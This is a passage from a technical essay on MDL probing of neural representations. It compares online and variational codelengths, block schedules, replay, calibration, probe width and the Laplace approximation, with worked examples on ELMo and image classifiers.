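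Voita and Titov found the agreement on ELMo "rather surprising" given the earlier results on images. They speculate that those earlier results were due to the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used, and a rough calculation supports this.

Blier and Ollivier used a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each weight. Weights that stay at the prior add nothing to the codelength, but they add noise to a hidden unit's output. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers. If each has a size of about 1 and all the unit's weights stay at the prior, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. Cutting this noise to a tenth takes at least 2.6 bits per weight, or about 8,000 bits for the unit. A layer of 256 such units would take at least 2 million bits, 12 times the uniform codelength of the labels. Later layers can average out some of the noise, but a network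 can have few precise weights if its codelength is to stay below the uniform codelength.

The sparsity-inducing priors that Voita and Titov used avoid much of this overhead by switching off whole neurons. Blier and Ollivier do not report trying such a prior, so their finding that the prior made little difference may apply only to the kinds they tested. Voita and Titov did not rerun the image experiments with their method.

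How much the network has to learn probably matters too. ELMo had already turned text into useful vectors, and the probe at layer 1 could predict the tags with fewer than 100 hidden units and had almost a million labels to learn from. An image classifier has to learn to process raw pixels using 50,000 labels, so its weights must hold much more information. Any inefficiency in describing the weights then makes up a larger share of the codelength.

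Voita and Titov's results partly fit this explanation. On the Penn Treebank, the gap between the codes is widest for control tags at layer 2 (17%), the hardest case for the probe. On edge probing, it is widest at the embedding layer for relations (38%), a task with only 6,851 labels. But no experiment has applied both codes to the same networks while increasing their depth, so we don't know how much each of the prior, the architecture and the amount of data contributes to the gap.

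### Choosing a code

Voita and Titov treat the choice between the two codes as a matter of preference. The online code is easier to implement because it uses a standard probe with its usual training settings. The variational code requires Bayesian layers and a different loss, but it produces a pruned probe that a researcher can inspect.

The pruned probe is most useful when the tasks differ greatly, as real tags and control tags do. It distinguishes trained from random ELMo less clearly. For part-of-speech tagging at layer 1, the probe's two inner layers kept 42 and 172 of their 256 units with the trained model, and 50 and 228 with the random one.

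For ranking layers, the online code is the better default. It needs no prior over weights, so it avoids the arbitrary constant that comes with the log-uniform prior, and its data and model parts don't depend on how well a normal distribution matches the posterior. But it depends on ordinary training working well at every dataset size, and the constituent results suggest that training may not. If a conclusion rests on a small gap between layers, or on the size of a gain rather than just its direction, it helps to compute both codelengths and check that the two kinds of probe reach similar accuracy.

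Recent work mostly uses the online code. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit reasons in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They used models of up to 7 billion parameters to test methods that highlight the words responsible for a language model's answer. To see whether the highlights revealed an answer's source, they trained a small MLP to predict from the highlight scores whether the answer came from the supplied text or the model's memory, and measured the MLP's online codelength.

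They chose this code because the variational bound depends strongly on the prior and the family of distributions, and because Blier and Ollivier had found the bound loose. The dependence on the prior is a sound reason, but the looseness is a weaker one, because Blier and Ollivier found it with image classifiers, and on ELMo the variational codelengths were often shorter than the online ones.

Donoway and colleagues prefer the online code for studying fine-tuning because it doesn't require sending the model. They consider this an advantage for neural networks, where the number of parameters is a poor measure of effective complexity. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* also uses an online code, but updates one probe continually instead of retraining it. The probe predicts each batch before training on it, and the training data include a sample of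 older examples so the software doesn't have to keep the full history in memory.

Research on codes that describe the model explicitly continues outside probing. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) analyses two-part codes as training objectives for Transformers. When several hypotheses produce the same function, it defines the function's description length as that of the shortest one.

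Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two codes on a current language model's representations. The evidence that they agree for probes still comes from Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo. Larger models have longer vectors, which give a probe more weights for the same number of labels, and it is unclear whether the codes would still agree.

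## How much does the block schedule change the online codelength?

Retraining the probe less often makes the online codelength longer, because each probe is used to encode labels that a newer probe would predict better. If each block doubles the number of labels sent, learning typically takes 10% to 45% more bits than with retraining after every label. If each block multiplies that number by ten, learning can take one and a half to four times as many bits. A representation with lower loss at every dataset size has the shorter codelength on any schedule, but if two learning curves cross, the schedule can determine which representation has the shorter codelength.

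### The same losses on a coarser schedule

In the earlier example of 1,600 labels in four classes, the schedule was 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Suppose the researcher uses 100, 400 and 1,600 instead. The data stay the same, but the researcher never trains the probes for 200 and 800 labels. The probe trained on 100 labels now encodes labels 101 to 400, and the probe trained on 400 encodes the remaining 1,200:

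A: 100 × 2 + 300 × 1.20 + 1,200 × 0.50 = 1,160 bits

B: 100 × 2 + 300 × 1.80 + 1,200 × 1.00 = 1,940 bits

This assumes that the labels are in random order, so that a probe does as well on distant labels as on those just after its training set. A's codelength rises by 21%, from 960 bits, and B's by 31%, from 1,480 bits. B's rises more because its loss is still falling steeply after 400 labels. The gap between the two codelengths grows from 520 to 780 bits, and A's compression factor falls from 3.33 to 2.76.

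Both schedules rank A and B in the same order, but they could rank A and a third representation, C, differently. Suppose C's probes have losses of 1.10, 1.00, 0.60 and 0.20 bits per label after training on 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. C then takes 910 bits on the doubling schedule, 50 fewer than A, but 1,250 bits on the coarser schedule, 90 more than A. C's advantage on the doubling schedule comes mainly from the probe trained on 800 labels, which the coarser schedule omits.

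A researcher can check, without training many more probes, whether a finer schedule could reverse a ranking. The codelength is a sum of rectangles, each as tall as the learning curve at its left edge, as Whitney et al. note. If the loss falls steadily, the codelength that more frequent retraining would give lies between this sum and the smaller one obtained by using the curve's height at each right edge.

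The right edge of the last block is the loss on unseen labels of a probe trained on all 1,600 labels, which was 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B in the earlier example. With right edges and the same first block, A takes 200 + 80 + 100 + 140 + 240 = 760 bits and B takes 200 + 150 + 200 + 200 + 320 = 1,070. If the schedule includes the original sizes, A's codelength lies between 760 and 960 bits and B's between 1,070 and 1,480, however often the researcher retrains after the first 100 labels. The ranges don't overlap, so A has the shorter codelength under any such schedule.

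### A formula for the overhead

The overhead of a schedule has a simple form if the learning curve has one. The following derivation is not from the literature. Suppose that after *t* labels the probe's loss exceeds its eventual level by *c* *t*^(−*b*) bits, where *b* is between 0 and 1 and a larger *b* means that the excess falls faster. Suppose also that each block multiplies the total number of labels so far by *r*.

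If the researcher retrained after every label, the excess between *t* and *rt* would be approximately the area under the curve:

*c* *t*^(1−*b*) (*r*^(1−*b*) − 1) / (1 − *b*).

In the block code, the probe trained on *t* labels encodes all (*r* − 1)*t* labels in the block, each with an excess of *c* *t*^(−*b*). The total is *c*(*r* − 1)*t*^(1−*b*). Dividing this by the area gives the inflation:

(*r* − 1)(1 − *b*) / (*r*^(1−*b*) − 1).

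Neither *c* nor *t* appears in the result, so every block is inflated by the same factor, and so is their sum. Marty and colleagues chose exponentially growing blocks for the related reason that loss tends to change steadily with the logarithm of the dataset size.

The table gives the inflation for several growth factors. The last column gives the approximate number of labels summed over all the training sets, as a multiple of the dataset size *n*. This count excludes the extra probe that some researchers train on the full dataset.

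| Growth factor *r* | *b* = 0.25 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* close to 1 | Labels in all training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 2.4*n* |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.0*n* |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 2.16 | 0.33*n* |
| 10 | 1.46 | 2.08 | 3.91 | 0.11*n* |

Doubling is a reasonable compromise. Halving the overhead at *b* = 0.5, from 21% to 9%, takes 2.4 times as much training.

For ELMo's first contextual layer, Whitney et al. report an average part-of-speech loss of 0.74 nats after 461 labels and 0.08 nats after 474,838. Given these two points, *b* is about 0.32 if the loss eventually reaches zero and about 0.45 if it levels off at 0.05 nats. A doubling schedule would then increase the excess by 13% to 19%, and a tenfold schedule by 62% to 95%.

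The inflation applies only to the excess, so the whole codelength grows by a smaller percentage. If A's loss eventually settles at 0.30 bits per label, its 960 bits consist of 200 for the first block, 1,500 × 0.30 = 450 that even a fully trained probe would need, and 310 of excess from learning. The coarser schedule raises only the last figure, from 310 to 510. This 65% increase is larger than expected from the table for a move from *r* = 2 to *r* = 4, because most of A's drop in excess loss is steeper than the formula allows.

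*Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) fixes the number of blocks instead of the growth factor. It uses online codelengths to test whether extra information in the input, such as the answers to simpler subquestions in question answering, makes a dataset's labels easier to predict. There are always nine blocks, with 64 labels in the first and a constant ratio between successive sizes. The growth factor is about 1.9 for a dataset of 10,000 labels. For 100,000 labels it would be 2.5, and the inflation at *b* = 0.5 would rise from 19% to 29%. Fixing the number of blocks doesn't affect comparisons within a dataset, but it makes the code less efficient for larger datasets.

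### The first block

Every label in the first block takes log₂ K bits, however good the representation is, so the compression factor cannot exceed the total number of labels divided by the number in the first block. In Voita and Titov's schedule, the first block is 0.1% of the data, which limits the factor to 1,000, far above the factors they measured. The limit is 156 with 64 of 10,000 labels in the first block, 16 with 100 of 1,600, as in the example, and 10 with ten blocks of equal size.

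The first block also brings the ratio between different representations' codelengths closer to 1. B's codelength is 1.54 times A's, but the ratio would be 1.68 without the 200 bits that the first block adds to both.

A large first block can hide a difference in codelength. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, made images by superimposing three handwritten digits, one each in red, green and blue. The label was always the red digit. After training on 100,000 examples, networks given only the red channel were not clearly better on held-out images than networks also given the irrelevant channels, but their codelength was about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter. The other networks fell behind by hundreds of nats in the first 2,000 or so examples, before they had learned to ignore the irrelevant channels. If the first block had been 2% of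 the data, all the networks would have encoded those examples with the uniform code, and much of the difference would have disappeared.

A very small first block has the opposite problem, because the first probes train on very few labels. Voita and Titov's relation task has 6,851 labels, so with a first block of 0.1%, the first probe trains on about 7 labels and the next three on roughly 14, 27 and 55. These probes encode few labels, but on a small dataset those labels can still be a noticeable share of the codelength. If the first 219 labels (3.2% of the data) took 5 bits each, they would add about 1,100 bits, or 12% of the online codelength that Voita and Titov report for ELMo's first contextual layer.

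Marty and colleagues encode the first block with an untrained network instead of the uniform code. Random initial weights usually give predictions close to uniform, so this makes little difference, but anyone reproducing the codelength needs to know which method was used.

### Catching up and switching

A flexible probe that overfits its first few labels can start out worse than the uniform code. In the four-class example, suppose that a large probe uses 4 bits per label on labels 101 to 200 and 2.5 on labels 201 to 400. The uniform code uses 2 bits per label, so the probe uses 100 × 2 + 200 × 0.5 = 300 bits more over these labels. Those extra bits stay in the total codelength however well the probe does later. If it then saves 1.5 bits per label relative to the uniform code, it needs another 200 labels to offset them.

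Blier and Ollivier call this the catch-up phenomenon, a term they take from a 2012 paper by van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij. Because of it, their best network on CIFAR10, a VGG-type deep convolutional network, needed 5,000 labels to overtake the uniform code. A network with a single hidden layer of 5,000 units did worse than the uniform code for about the first 10,000 labels.

One remedy is to switch models as the data grow. For each block, Alice picks the model that encodes it in the fewest bits and tells Bob which one. Blier and Ollivier gave her four options: the uniform code, a small convolutional network, and the VGG network trained either with both batch normalisation and altered copies of the images or with neither. Switching reduced the codelength on CIFAR10 from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. The self-switching code described earlier, which chooses how many epochs to train a single network,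 came within 300 bits of that. On MNIST, where the online code was already very short, switching saved only 0.05 kbits.

Alice must include her choices in the message because she makes them after seeing the labels. Suppose she has four models, each giving nearly all the probability to a different one of four classes. If each block contains only one label, she can always pick the model that predicts it. The label then takes almost no bits, but Bob can't decode it unless he knows which model she picked, and telling him takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as the uniform code. If a researcher left those bits out, the codelength would appear to be almost zero.

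Choosing a model for each block adds little to the codelength when the blocks are large. Blier and Ollivier's schedule for CIFAR10 has 13 blocks after the first, so choosing among four models for each takes 26 bits in total. Perez and colleagues chose among ten language models for each block and added log₂ 10 bits per choice, or 27 bits for the eight blocks after the first. The choice adds more bits per label when the blocks are tiny. For the 7 labels that follow the first block of the relation task, choosing among ten models would add almost half a bit per label.

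The same reasoning applies to settings that a researcher picks by comparing total codelengths. Bornschein and colleagues sampled up to 250 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and reported the best. If Bob has the list of combinations, Alice can identify the best one in 8 bits. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* used a guided search of 100 trials to minimise the total codelength. Later trials in such a search depend on the results of earlier ones, which Bob cannot compute without the labels, so Alice would have to send the eight settings themselves. At 16 bits each, they would take 128 bits.

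These bits are negligible on most datasets. Uneven searching is a more serious risk when comparing layers, because a layer with more trials has more chances to get a short codelength. Each layer should get the same number of trials over the same range of settings.

### Calibration

Much of the codelength added by early overfitting comes from overconfidence, which a researcher can reduce without changing the probe's weights. Temperature calibration multiplies all the probe's scores by the same positive number before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A number below 1 moves the probabilities closer together but keeps their order, so accuracy stays the same.

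Suppose a two-class probe always gives its preferred class a score of 4 and the other a score of 0, and is right on three labels out of four. These scores give the preferred class a probability of 0.982. Each correct label then takes 0.03 bits and each wrong one 5.80, so the average is 1.47 bits per label, worse than the uniform code's 1 bit. Multiplying the scores by 0.25 lowers the probability to 0.731. Correct labels then take 0.45 bits and wrong ones 1.89, so the average falls to 0.81 bits.

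To choose the multiplier, Alice and Bob need labels that the probe has not trained on. In their block codes, Bornschein and colleagues set aside 10% of the labels already sent for this purpose. Perez and colleagues made the same 90/10 split, and also used the 10% to choose other settings and decide when to stop training. This method is least reliable early in the code, when the probe is most overconfident, because 10% of a first block of 64 labels is only about six labels.

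For probes that update continuously, Bornschein and colleagues propose forward calibration, which sets no labels aside. Alice encodes each new batch of labels, uses it to adjust the multiplier by one small step, and only then trains the probe on it. The multiplier therefore adapts to predictions on labels the probe has not yet seen. This adds almost no computation, because encoding the batch already requires computing the scores. When Bornschein and colleagues added forward calibration to networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), the codelengths fell by 2% to 3%.

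Calibration and switching both shorten the codelength of early blocks, so they can change how probes of different sizes compare. Without them, a large probe may have a long total codelength because its first few predictions were overconfident, even if it learns quickly afterwards.

### Replacing blocks with replay

Retraining from scratch repeats a lot of work, since each training set contains all the earlier ones. Bornschein and colleagues compared this standard method with three alternatives that keep the weights.

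Continued fine-tuning, which Yang and colleagues also used, still has blocks. The other two methods use small batches instead. The network encodes a batch of new labels, trains on it, and then trains on a selection of older examples, a step called replay. Without replay, the network would train on each label only once.

A replay buffer keeps older examples in memory and draws from them at random. If the buffer is too small for the whole dataset, it has to discard some. Bornschein and colleagues found that this increased the codelength considerably, and that keeping a random sample of past examples was much worse than keeping the most recent ones. They suggest this is because some examples never enter the random sample, so the network never revisits them.

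Replay streams avoid the memory limit by reading from disk. Each stream is a pointer that moves through the dataset in its original order. For every new example, the software also takes the next example from each of K streams (here K is the number of streams, not of classes) and trains on it. At step *t*, each stream returns to the beginning with probability 1/*t*. The chance that a stream has gone the last *a* steps without returning is then

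(1 − 1/*t*)(1 − 1/(*t* − 1)) … (1 − 1/(*t* − *a* + 1)) = (*t* − *a*)/*t*.

At step 1,000, for example, a stream has a 75% chance of being more than 250 steps into the data. A position chosen uniformly at random from the data sent so far has the same chance, so the streams together approximate random sampling from that data.

With K streams, the network processes about (K + 1)*n* examples in total, about as many as a block code with a doubling schedule that trains each probe for K + 1 epochs. An ordinary buffer is often enough for probing. For example, ELMo's vectors for the 950,028 words of the Penn Treebank take about 3.9 gigabytes per layer at 4 bytes per number.

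Bornschein and colleagues ran each method with 250 random combinations of settings, or 100 on ImageNet. The settings included the width of the network and the amount of training, so the computation varied by a factor of about 100. They compared the shortest codelength that each method achieved for a given amount of computation. Replay streams gave the shortest codelengths over most of the range of computation on CIFAR10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

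The exception was CIFAR-100 with the largest amounts of computation, where retraining from scratch gave the shortest codelengths. Just after each retraining, the new network predicted labels better than the one trained with replay, while a fine-tuned network did about as well as the one trained with replay. Bornschein and colleagues attribute this to the warm-starting problem, in which a network that first trains on part of a dataset generalises worse than one that trains on all of it from the start. Consistent with this, the VGG network trained with replay on CIFAR-100 had a final test error of 32.0%, compared with 28.1% after conventional training.

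Their best codelengths were shorter than earlier ones. On CIFAR10 they report 22,100 nats (31.9 kbits), compared with Blier and Ollivier's 45.3 kbits without switching and 34.6 kbits with it. For one standard network on ImageNet, the codelength fell from 4.8 to 3.2 million bits.

Replay accounts for only part of the improvement, though. The CIFAR10 network had a codelength of 46.7 kbits without forward calibration, label smoothing (which discourages predictions close to 0 or 1) and weight standardisation (which rescales the weights of each convolutional filter). That is slightly longer than Blier and Ollivier's block code. Weight standardisation alone reduced the codelength to 38.1 kbits, and all three together reduced it to 33.6. Details of the network and its training can therefore affect the codelength more than the choice between blocks and replay.

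The best form of replay depends on the order of the data. On shuffled datasets, nearly uniform replay gave the shortest codelengths. Bornschein and colleagues also encoded the locations of 37 million photographs in chronological order, and replaying mostly recent examples worked better there. A researcher who probes a corpus in its original order may face a similar choice.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* applied replay streams to probes that separate high-frequency from low-frequency sine waves. The search allowed one to five streams, whereas Bornschein and colleagues typically used 25 to 100, so the probes trained on each label far fewer times. That may be enough for an easy task, and the labels were highly compressible at the model's four inner stages. With random labels, the codelengths were at least as long as the uniform code's.

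The streams in that study also return to the start with a fixed probability between 0.01 and 0.2, instead of 1/*t*. If they otherwise work as Bornschein and colleagues describe, each stream advances only 5 to 100 steps on average before it returns. On a long dataset, the probe would repeatedly train on the beginning and seldom revisit the middle. The code is still valid because Bob could follow the same rule, but the probe would probably learn more slowly than with uniform replay. The study has no block code for comparison, so the effect on its codelengths is unknown.

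### The order of the data

Random ordering adds variance to the codelength, and Whitney et al. warn that this variance can be large on small datasets. The early probes vary with the few examples they are trained on, and each small block gives a noisy measure of its probe's quality.

Repeating the whole procedure with several random orders reduces both kinds of noise. Perez and colleagues report the mean and standard error over five random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the initial weights. To save computation, they searched for good settings with only the first seed and reused them for the other four.

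Whitney et al. instead estimate the expected learning curve. At each dataset size, they train probes on random samples of the data (eight for MNIST, four for ELMo) and average the losses. On MNIST they measure each loss on the full test set instead of the next block, which removes most of the noise from small blocks. Multiplying each average loss by the length of its block and adding the results gives an estimate of the expected codelength.

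Using the same orders for every representation, as Donoway and colleagues recommend, also lets a researcher look at the differences within each order. Suppose that five orders give these codelengths for A and for another representation, D:

| Order | A (bits) | D (bits) | D − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 930 | 945 | 15 |
| 2 | 985 | 998 | 13 |
| 3 | 950 | 967 | 17 |
| 4 | 990 | 1,003 | 13 |
| 5 | 945 | 962 | 17 |
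| **Mean** | **960** | **975** | **15** |

An order that is bad for A is also bad for D, so the difference between them hardly varies across orders. The mean difference of 15 bits has a standard error of 0.9 bits, which makes D's disadvantage clear. If the researcher treated the two columns as independent, the standard error would be 16 bits and the difference would look like noise. Readers cannot recover the paired differences from a paper that gives only a mean and standard error for each representation.

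### What to report about a schedule

A paper should list the dataset sizes at which the researcher retrained the probe, the code used for the first block, and the average loss in bits on each later block. From these losses, readers can calculate the codelength on a coarser schedule, as with A and B above, or leave out the first block. They can also see whether any block took more than log₂ K bits per label, which is a sign of the catch-up phenomenon. If the paper also reports the held-out loss of a probe trained on all the labels, readers can work out how much a finer schedule could shorten the codelength.

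The paper should also state whether each probe started from new weights, how the researcher calibrated it, and whether the codelength includes the bits for any choice between models or stopping times. For a code with replay, the paper should report the batch size, the number of streams and the rule for resetting them instead of the block sizes, and it can give the average loss over successive stretches of the data. It should give the number of random data orders, whether all representations shared them, and the standard error of the differences between representations.

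## How much does the choice of probe change the codelength?

When Voita and Titov probed ELMo for part-of-speech tags, the choice of probe changed the online codelength by at most about 10%, and every probe they tried ranked the layers in the same order. For control tags, the codelength could be two-thirds longer with a narrow probe than with a wide one. Control tags took more bits than real tags with every probe, but the size of the difference depended on the probe.

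### Ten probes on the same labels

Voita and Titov repeated their Penn Treebank experiment with one or two hidden layers and 50 to 1,000 units in each. Each cell below gives the online codelength for real tags followed by the one for control tags, in kbits of 1,024 bits:

| Hidden layers | Units in each | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 173 / 302 | 96 / 515 | 115 / 717 |
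| 2 | 500 | 170 / 313 | 93 / 547 | 112 / 755 |
| 2 | 250 | 169 / 328 | 91 / 582 | 112 / 799 |
| 2 | 100 | 167 / 367 | 91 / 678 | 112 / 901 |
| 2 | 50 | 166 / 416 | 93 / 781 | 116 / 1,007 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 166 / 275 | 88 / 477 | 107 / 696 |
| 1 | 500 | 164 / 295 | 88 / 516 | 107 / 736 |
| 1 | 250 | 164 / 316 | 87 / 574 | 109 / 795 |
| 1 | 100 | 163 / 374 | 87 / 683 | 109 / 905 |
| 1 | 50 | 164 / 438 | 90 / 790 | 114 / 1,016 |

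At layer 1, the online codelength stays between 87 and 96 kbits for real tags but ranges from 477 to 790 for control tags. The variational code varies less, from 82 to 85 kbits for real tags and from 468 to 648 for control tags.

For real tags, layer 1 has the shortest codelength and layer 0 the longest in all ten settings, under both codes. The three layers' ranges don't overlap, so the order would hold even if a researcher used a different probe for each layer. For control tags, the codelength grows from layer 0 to layer 2 when the probe stays the same, but the order can change when the probe differs between layers. For example, the codelength is 790 kbits at layer 1 with a probe that has one hidden layer of 50 units, but only 696 kbits at layer 2 with a 1,000-unit probe.

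Accuracy is much less dependable. At layer 0, it is higher for control tags than for real tags in eight of the ten settings. Only the 50-unit probes are more accurate on real tags.

At layer 0, online coding gives a code for the control task that is 1.66 to 2.67 times as long as the code for the real task. It is at least twice as long only when the probe has 50 or 100 units. With variational coding, the ratio ranges from 1.59 to 2.11. At layer 1, the ratio with online coding ranges from 5.4 to 8.8.

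The gap in codelength between control and real tags is also a poor way to rank layers. Layer 1 has the shorter code for real tags, but the gap is wider at layer 2 in every setting because control tags are harder to learn there. Hewitt and Liang found the same conflict when they measured accuracy. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0), so they were unsure which layer represents parts of speech better.

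The random seed matters less than the width. Which of the two contextual layers was more accurate depended on the seed, but their codelengths stayed well apart for all five seeds. This is probably because the layers differ much more in codelength than in accuracy. With the default probe, layer 2's online codelength is 20% longer than layer 1's, but its accuracy is only 0.2 points lower. The results for the five seeds are all from the default probe, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, so they don't show how much the codelengths of narrow probes vary with the seed.

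The ten settings also include no linear probes and no regularisation. Dropout might have raised some control codelengths and lowered others. When Hewitt and Liang applied dropout at a rate of 0.4, control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 67.3% for the linear probe but rose from 93.2% to 94.1% for the MLP with two hidden layers.

### The fewest bits that control tags can take

No probe can shorten the control code indefinitely. As explained earlier, Alice has to send each word type's random tag at least once. This takes H bits on average, where H is the entropy of the distribution from which the experimenters drew the tags. With V word types, the floor is therefore

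V × H bits.

The scores in *Controlling Complexity in Part-of-Speech Induction* (2014) give a lower bound on H for the Penn Treebank's 45 tags. The paper clusters words without using the tags, then compares the clusters with the tags using the variation of information (VI) and the V-measure (V-score). These measures are defined so that the entropy of the tags plus the entropy of the clusters equals VI / (1 − V-score). One of the paper's systems has a VI of 3.59 and a V-score of 0.626, so the two entropies add up to 9.6 bits. If the system used 45 clusters, their entropy is at most log₂ 45 = 5.5 bits, so the entropy of the tags is at least 4.1 bits.

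Voita and Titov don't report the number of word types. If there were 40,000, the floor would be 40,000 × 4.1 bits, or about 160 kbits. Each additional 10,000 word types would raise it by about 40 kbits. On these assumptions, the shortest online code for control tags, 275 kbits at layer 0, is about 1.7 times the floor.

Some of the excess comes from the block schedule. Suppose a word first appears in the second half of the data and occurs there five times. The last probe has trained only on the first half, so it has not learned the word's tag. Encoding the tags of all five occurrences takes about 5 × 4.1 = 20.5 bits, instead of 4.1 bits for one.

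The floor is the same for every layer, so it can't be why the same probe's codelength grows from 275 kbits at layer 0 to 696 kbits at layer 2.

With 40,000 word types, the floor would also be far above the 87 kbits that real tags need at layer 1, so no probe could encode the control tags as compactly as the real ones at that layer. But at layer 0, real tags take at least 163 kbits, about the same as the floor. Much of the gap at layer 0 could therefore come from how inefficiently the probes memorise, which would explain why it changes so much with their width.

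### Why narrow probes need more bits for control tags

A probe with one hidden layer of 50 units reduces each vector of 1,024 numbers to 50 before it predicts a tag. It has about 53,000 weights, while a probe with 1,000 units has 1.07 million. To hold 164,000 bits of arbitrary word-tag pairs, the narrow probe would have to store about 3 bits in each weight, and the wide one only 0.15. When a probe can't store a word's tag, Alice has to send bits for it at every occurrence, not just the first.

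The accuracies roughly fit this account. At layer 1, cutting the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 50 lowers control accuracy from 92.7% to 82.0%, while accuracy on real tags barely changes. If each additional control error took 4.1 bits, the codelength would increase by about 407 kbits over the dataset. The measured increase is 313 kbits. The match can only be rough because the accuracies are for fully trained probes, while the codelength also includes earlier ones.

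Real tags follow regularities that a small network can represent, so a narrow probe is enough. A probe with 20 times as many weights shortens the online code only slightly, from 90 kbits to 88. Width would matter more if the larger probe badly overfitted the early blocks.

### What the pruned probes add

After pruning, Voita and Titov's variational probes with two hidden layers of 1,000 units had these sizes, from which the weight counts follow:

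| ELMo layer | Tags | Inputs – first layer – second layer | Weights left | Codelength (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | real | 406 – 33 – 49 | 17,000 | 163 |
| 0 | control | 427 – 214 – 137 | 127,000 | 267 |
| 1 | real | 664 – 55 – 35 | 40,000 | 85 |
| 1 | control | 824 – 272 – 260 | 307,000 | 470 |
| 2 | real | 750 – 75 – 41 | 61,000 | 103 |
| 2 | control | 815 – 308 – 481 | 421,000 | 612 |

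The probe for control tags is about seven times as large as the one for real tags at every layer, not just layer 1.

But the size of the pruned probe can't replace the codelength. For real tags, layer 0 has the smallest probe but the longest code. More neurons can't supply the context that layer 0's vectors lack, so the uncertainty stays in the data part of the code. Ranking layers by the size of the pruned probe would put layer 0 first and layer 2 last.

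The pruned sizes are more useful for choosing a width. At layer 1, the pruned probe for control tags kept 272 and 260 units in its two hidden layers. The variational codelength for those tags is 470 kbits with 1,000, 500 or 250 units in each hidden layer, then rises to 492 with 100 and 605 with 50. The pruned sizes are a less accurate guide at layer 2. The pruned probe there kept 481 units in its second hidden layer, but a probe with only 250 gives the same codelength to within 1 kbit, so pruning evidently doesn't always find the smallest adequate network.

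### The case for a different probe for each representation

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that using only one probe in a study might be misleading. Suppose a label depends on whether two elements of the vector have the same sign. A small MLP could learn this rule easily, but a linear probe can't, so it would need about 1 bit per label if the two classes were equally common. A comparison that used only linear probes would rank this representation below one that holds less information about the label but in a linear form.

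Immer and colleagues' remedy is to score each representation with the probe that suits it best. The score is the evidence, which is the probability a probe assigns to the observed labels, averaged over the prior on its weights. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple to fit the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other possible labellings. For each representation, they take the highest evidence over a family of linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. They also adjust the weight decay of each layer, which amounts to adjusting the width of a normal prior over its weights.

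They applied this to 28 tasks. The word-level tasks, in six languages, covered part of speech, tense, number, case and the grammatical relation between two words. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector built partly from the sequences of letters in it, and with random vectors. Random vectors never scored above trained ones. The best probe for random vectors was always linear, probably because the probe could only learn the most common label. For the other representations, the best probe on these tasks was usually nonlinear.

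Some rankings were unexpected. FastText scored higher than BERT for tense and for all the single-word tasks in Turkish, where words consist of many meaningful pieces. BERT scored higher for grammatical relations in every language. Among the sentence-level tasks, a linear probe was best for every representation on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and RTE (whether one text implies another). The evidence on these tasks was little better than for random vectors, so the probes may have mostly ignored the representations.

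Linear probes can also overfit. On German part-of-speech tagging with BERT, Immer and colleagues found that weakening a linear probe's weight decay widened the gap between its training and test losses and lowered the evidence.

The best probe varies across these results, which is a good reason not to assume that one architecture suits every representation. The results don't show how often a fixed probe would reverse a ranking, because the published scores come only from each representation's best probe. In the ELMo experiments, a fixed probe reversed no rankings. The case against a fixed probe is stronger when comparing models such as fastText and BERT, whose representations are very different, than when comparing layers of one model, which may work best with similar probes.

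### The Laplace approximation

The evidence is an intractable integral, so Immer and colleagues estimate it with the Laplace approximation. This replaces the function inside the integral with a bell-shaped curve centred on the function's peak.

Let θ* be the weights that maximise the probability of the labels times the prior density α. Ordinary training with weight decay looks for these weights. Let A be the matrix of second derivatives of −ln[*p*(Y | X, θ) α(θ)] at θ*, which measures how sharply the function falls away from its peak in each direction. The integral of a bell-shaped curve has a known formula, and taking its negative logarithm gives

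−log₂ *p*(Y | X) ≈ −log₂ *p*(Y | X, θ*) − log₂ α(θ*) + ½ log₂ det(A / 2π).

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the best weights. The other two terms together give the number of bits needed to encode the weights. A sharp peak makes the determinant large, which adds bits because the weights must be specified more precisely.

The estimate is close for the earlier example of ten labels, eight of them "noun". The prior for θ, the probability of a noun, was uniform between 0 and 1, so α = 1. The peak is at θ* = 0.8, where the labels take 7.22 bits. The second derivative there is 8/0.8² + 2/0.2² = 62.5, which adds ½ log₂(62.5 / 6.283) = 1.66 bits. The total is 8.88 bits, while the exact Bayesian codelength is 8.95.

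Here the Laplace estimate is below the exact value, which can never happen with the variational code. A Laplace estimate is therefore not guaranteed to be the length of any code Alice could use.

For a network with hidden units, the estimate can also overstate the codelength, because it covers only one peak of the posterior. Reordering the units produces equivalent peaks, 100! in all for a layer of 100. With the tanh units that Immer and colleagues used, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the predictions unchanged, which multiplies the number of peaks by 2¹⁰⁰. If the peaks are well separated, leaving out the others adds log₂(100!) + 100, or about 625 bits, for each hidden layer of this size. This puts MLPs at a disadvantage to linear probes, most noticeably on small datasets, yet MLPs usually beat them on the word-level tasks.

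The size of the matrix A is another difficulty. Even a linear probe on ELMo has about 46,000 weights, so A would have more than 2 billion entries. Immer and colleagues use a Kronecker-factored approximation, which builds the matrix for each layer of the probe from two much smaller matrices.

### From evidence to the shortest code

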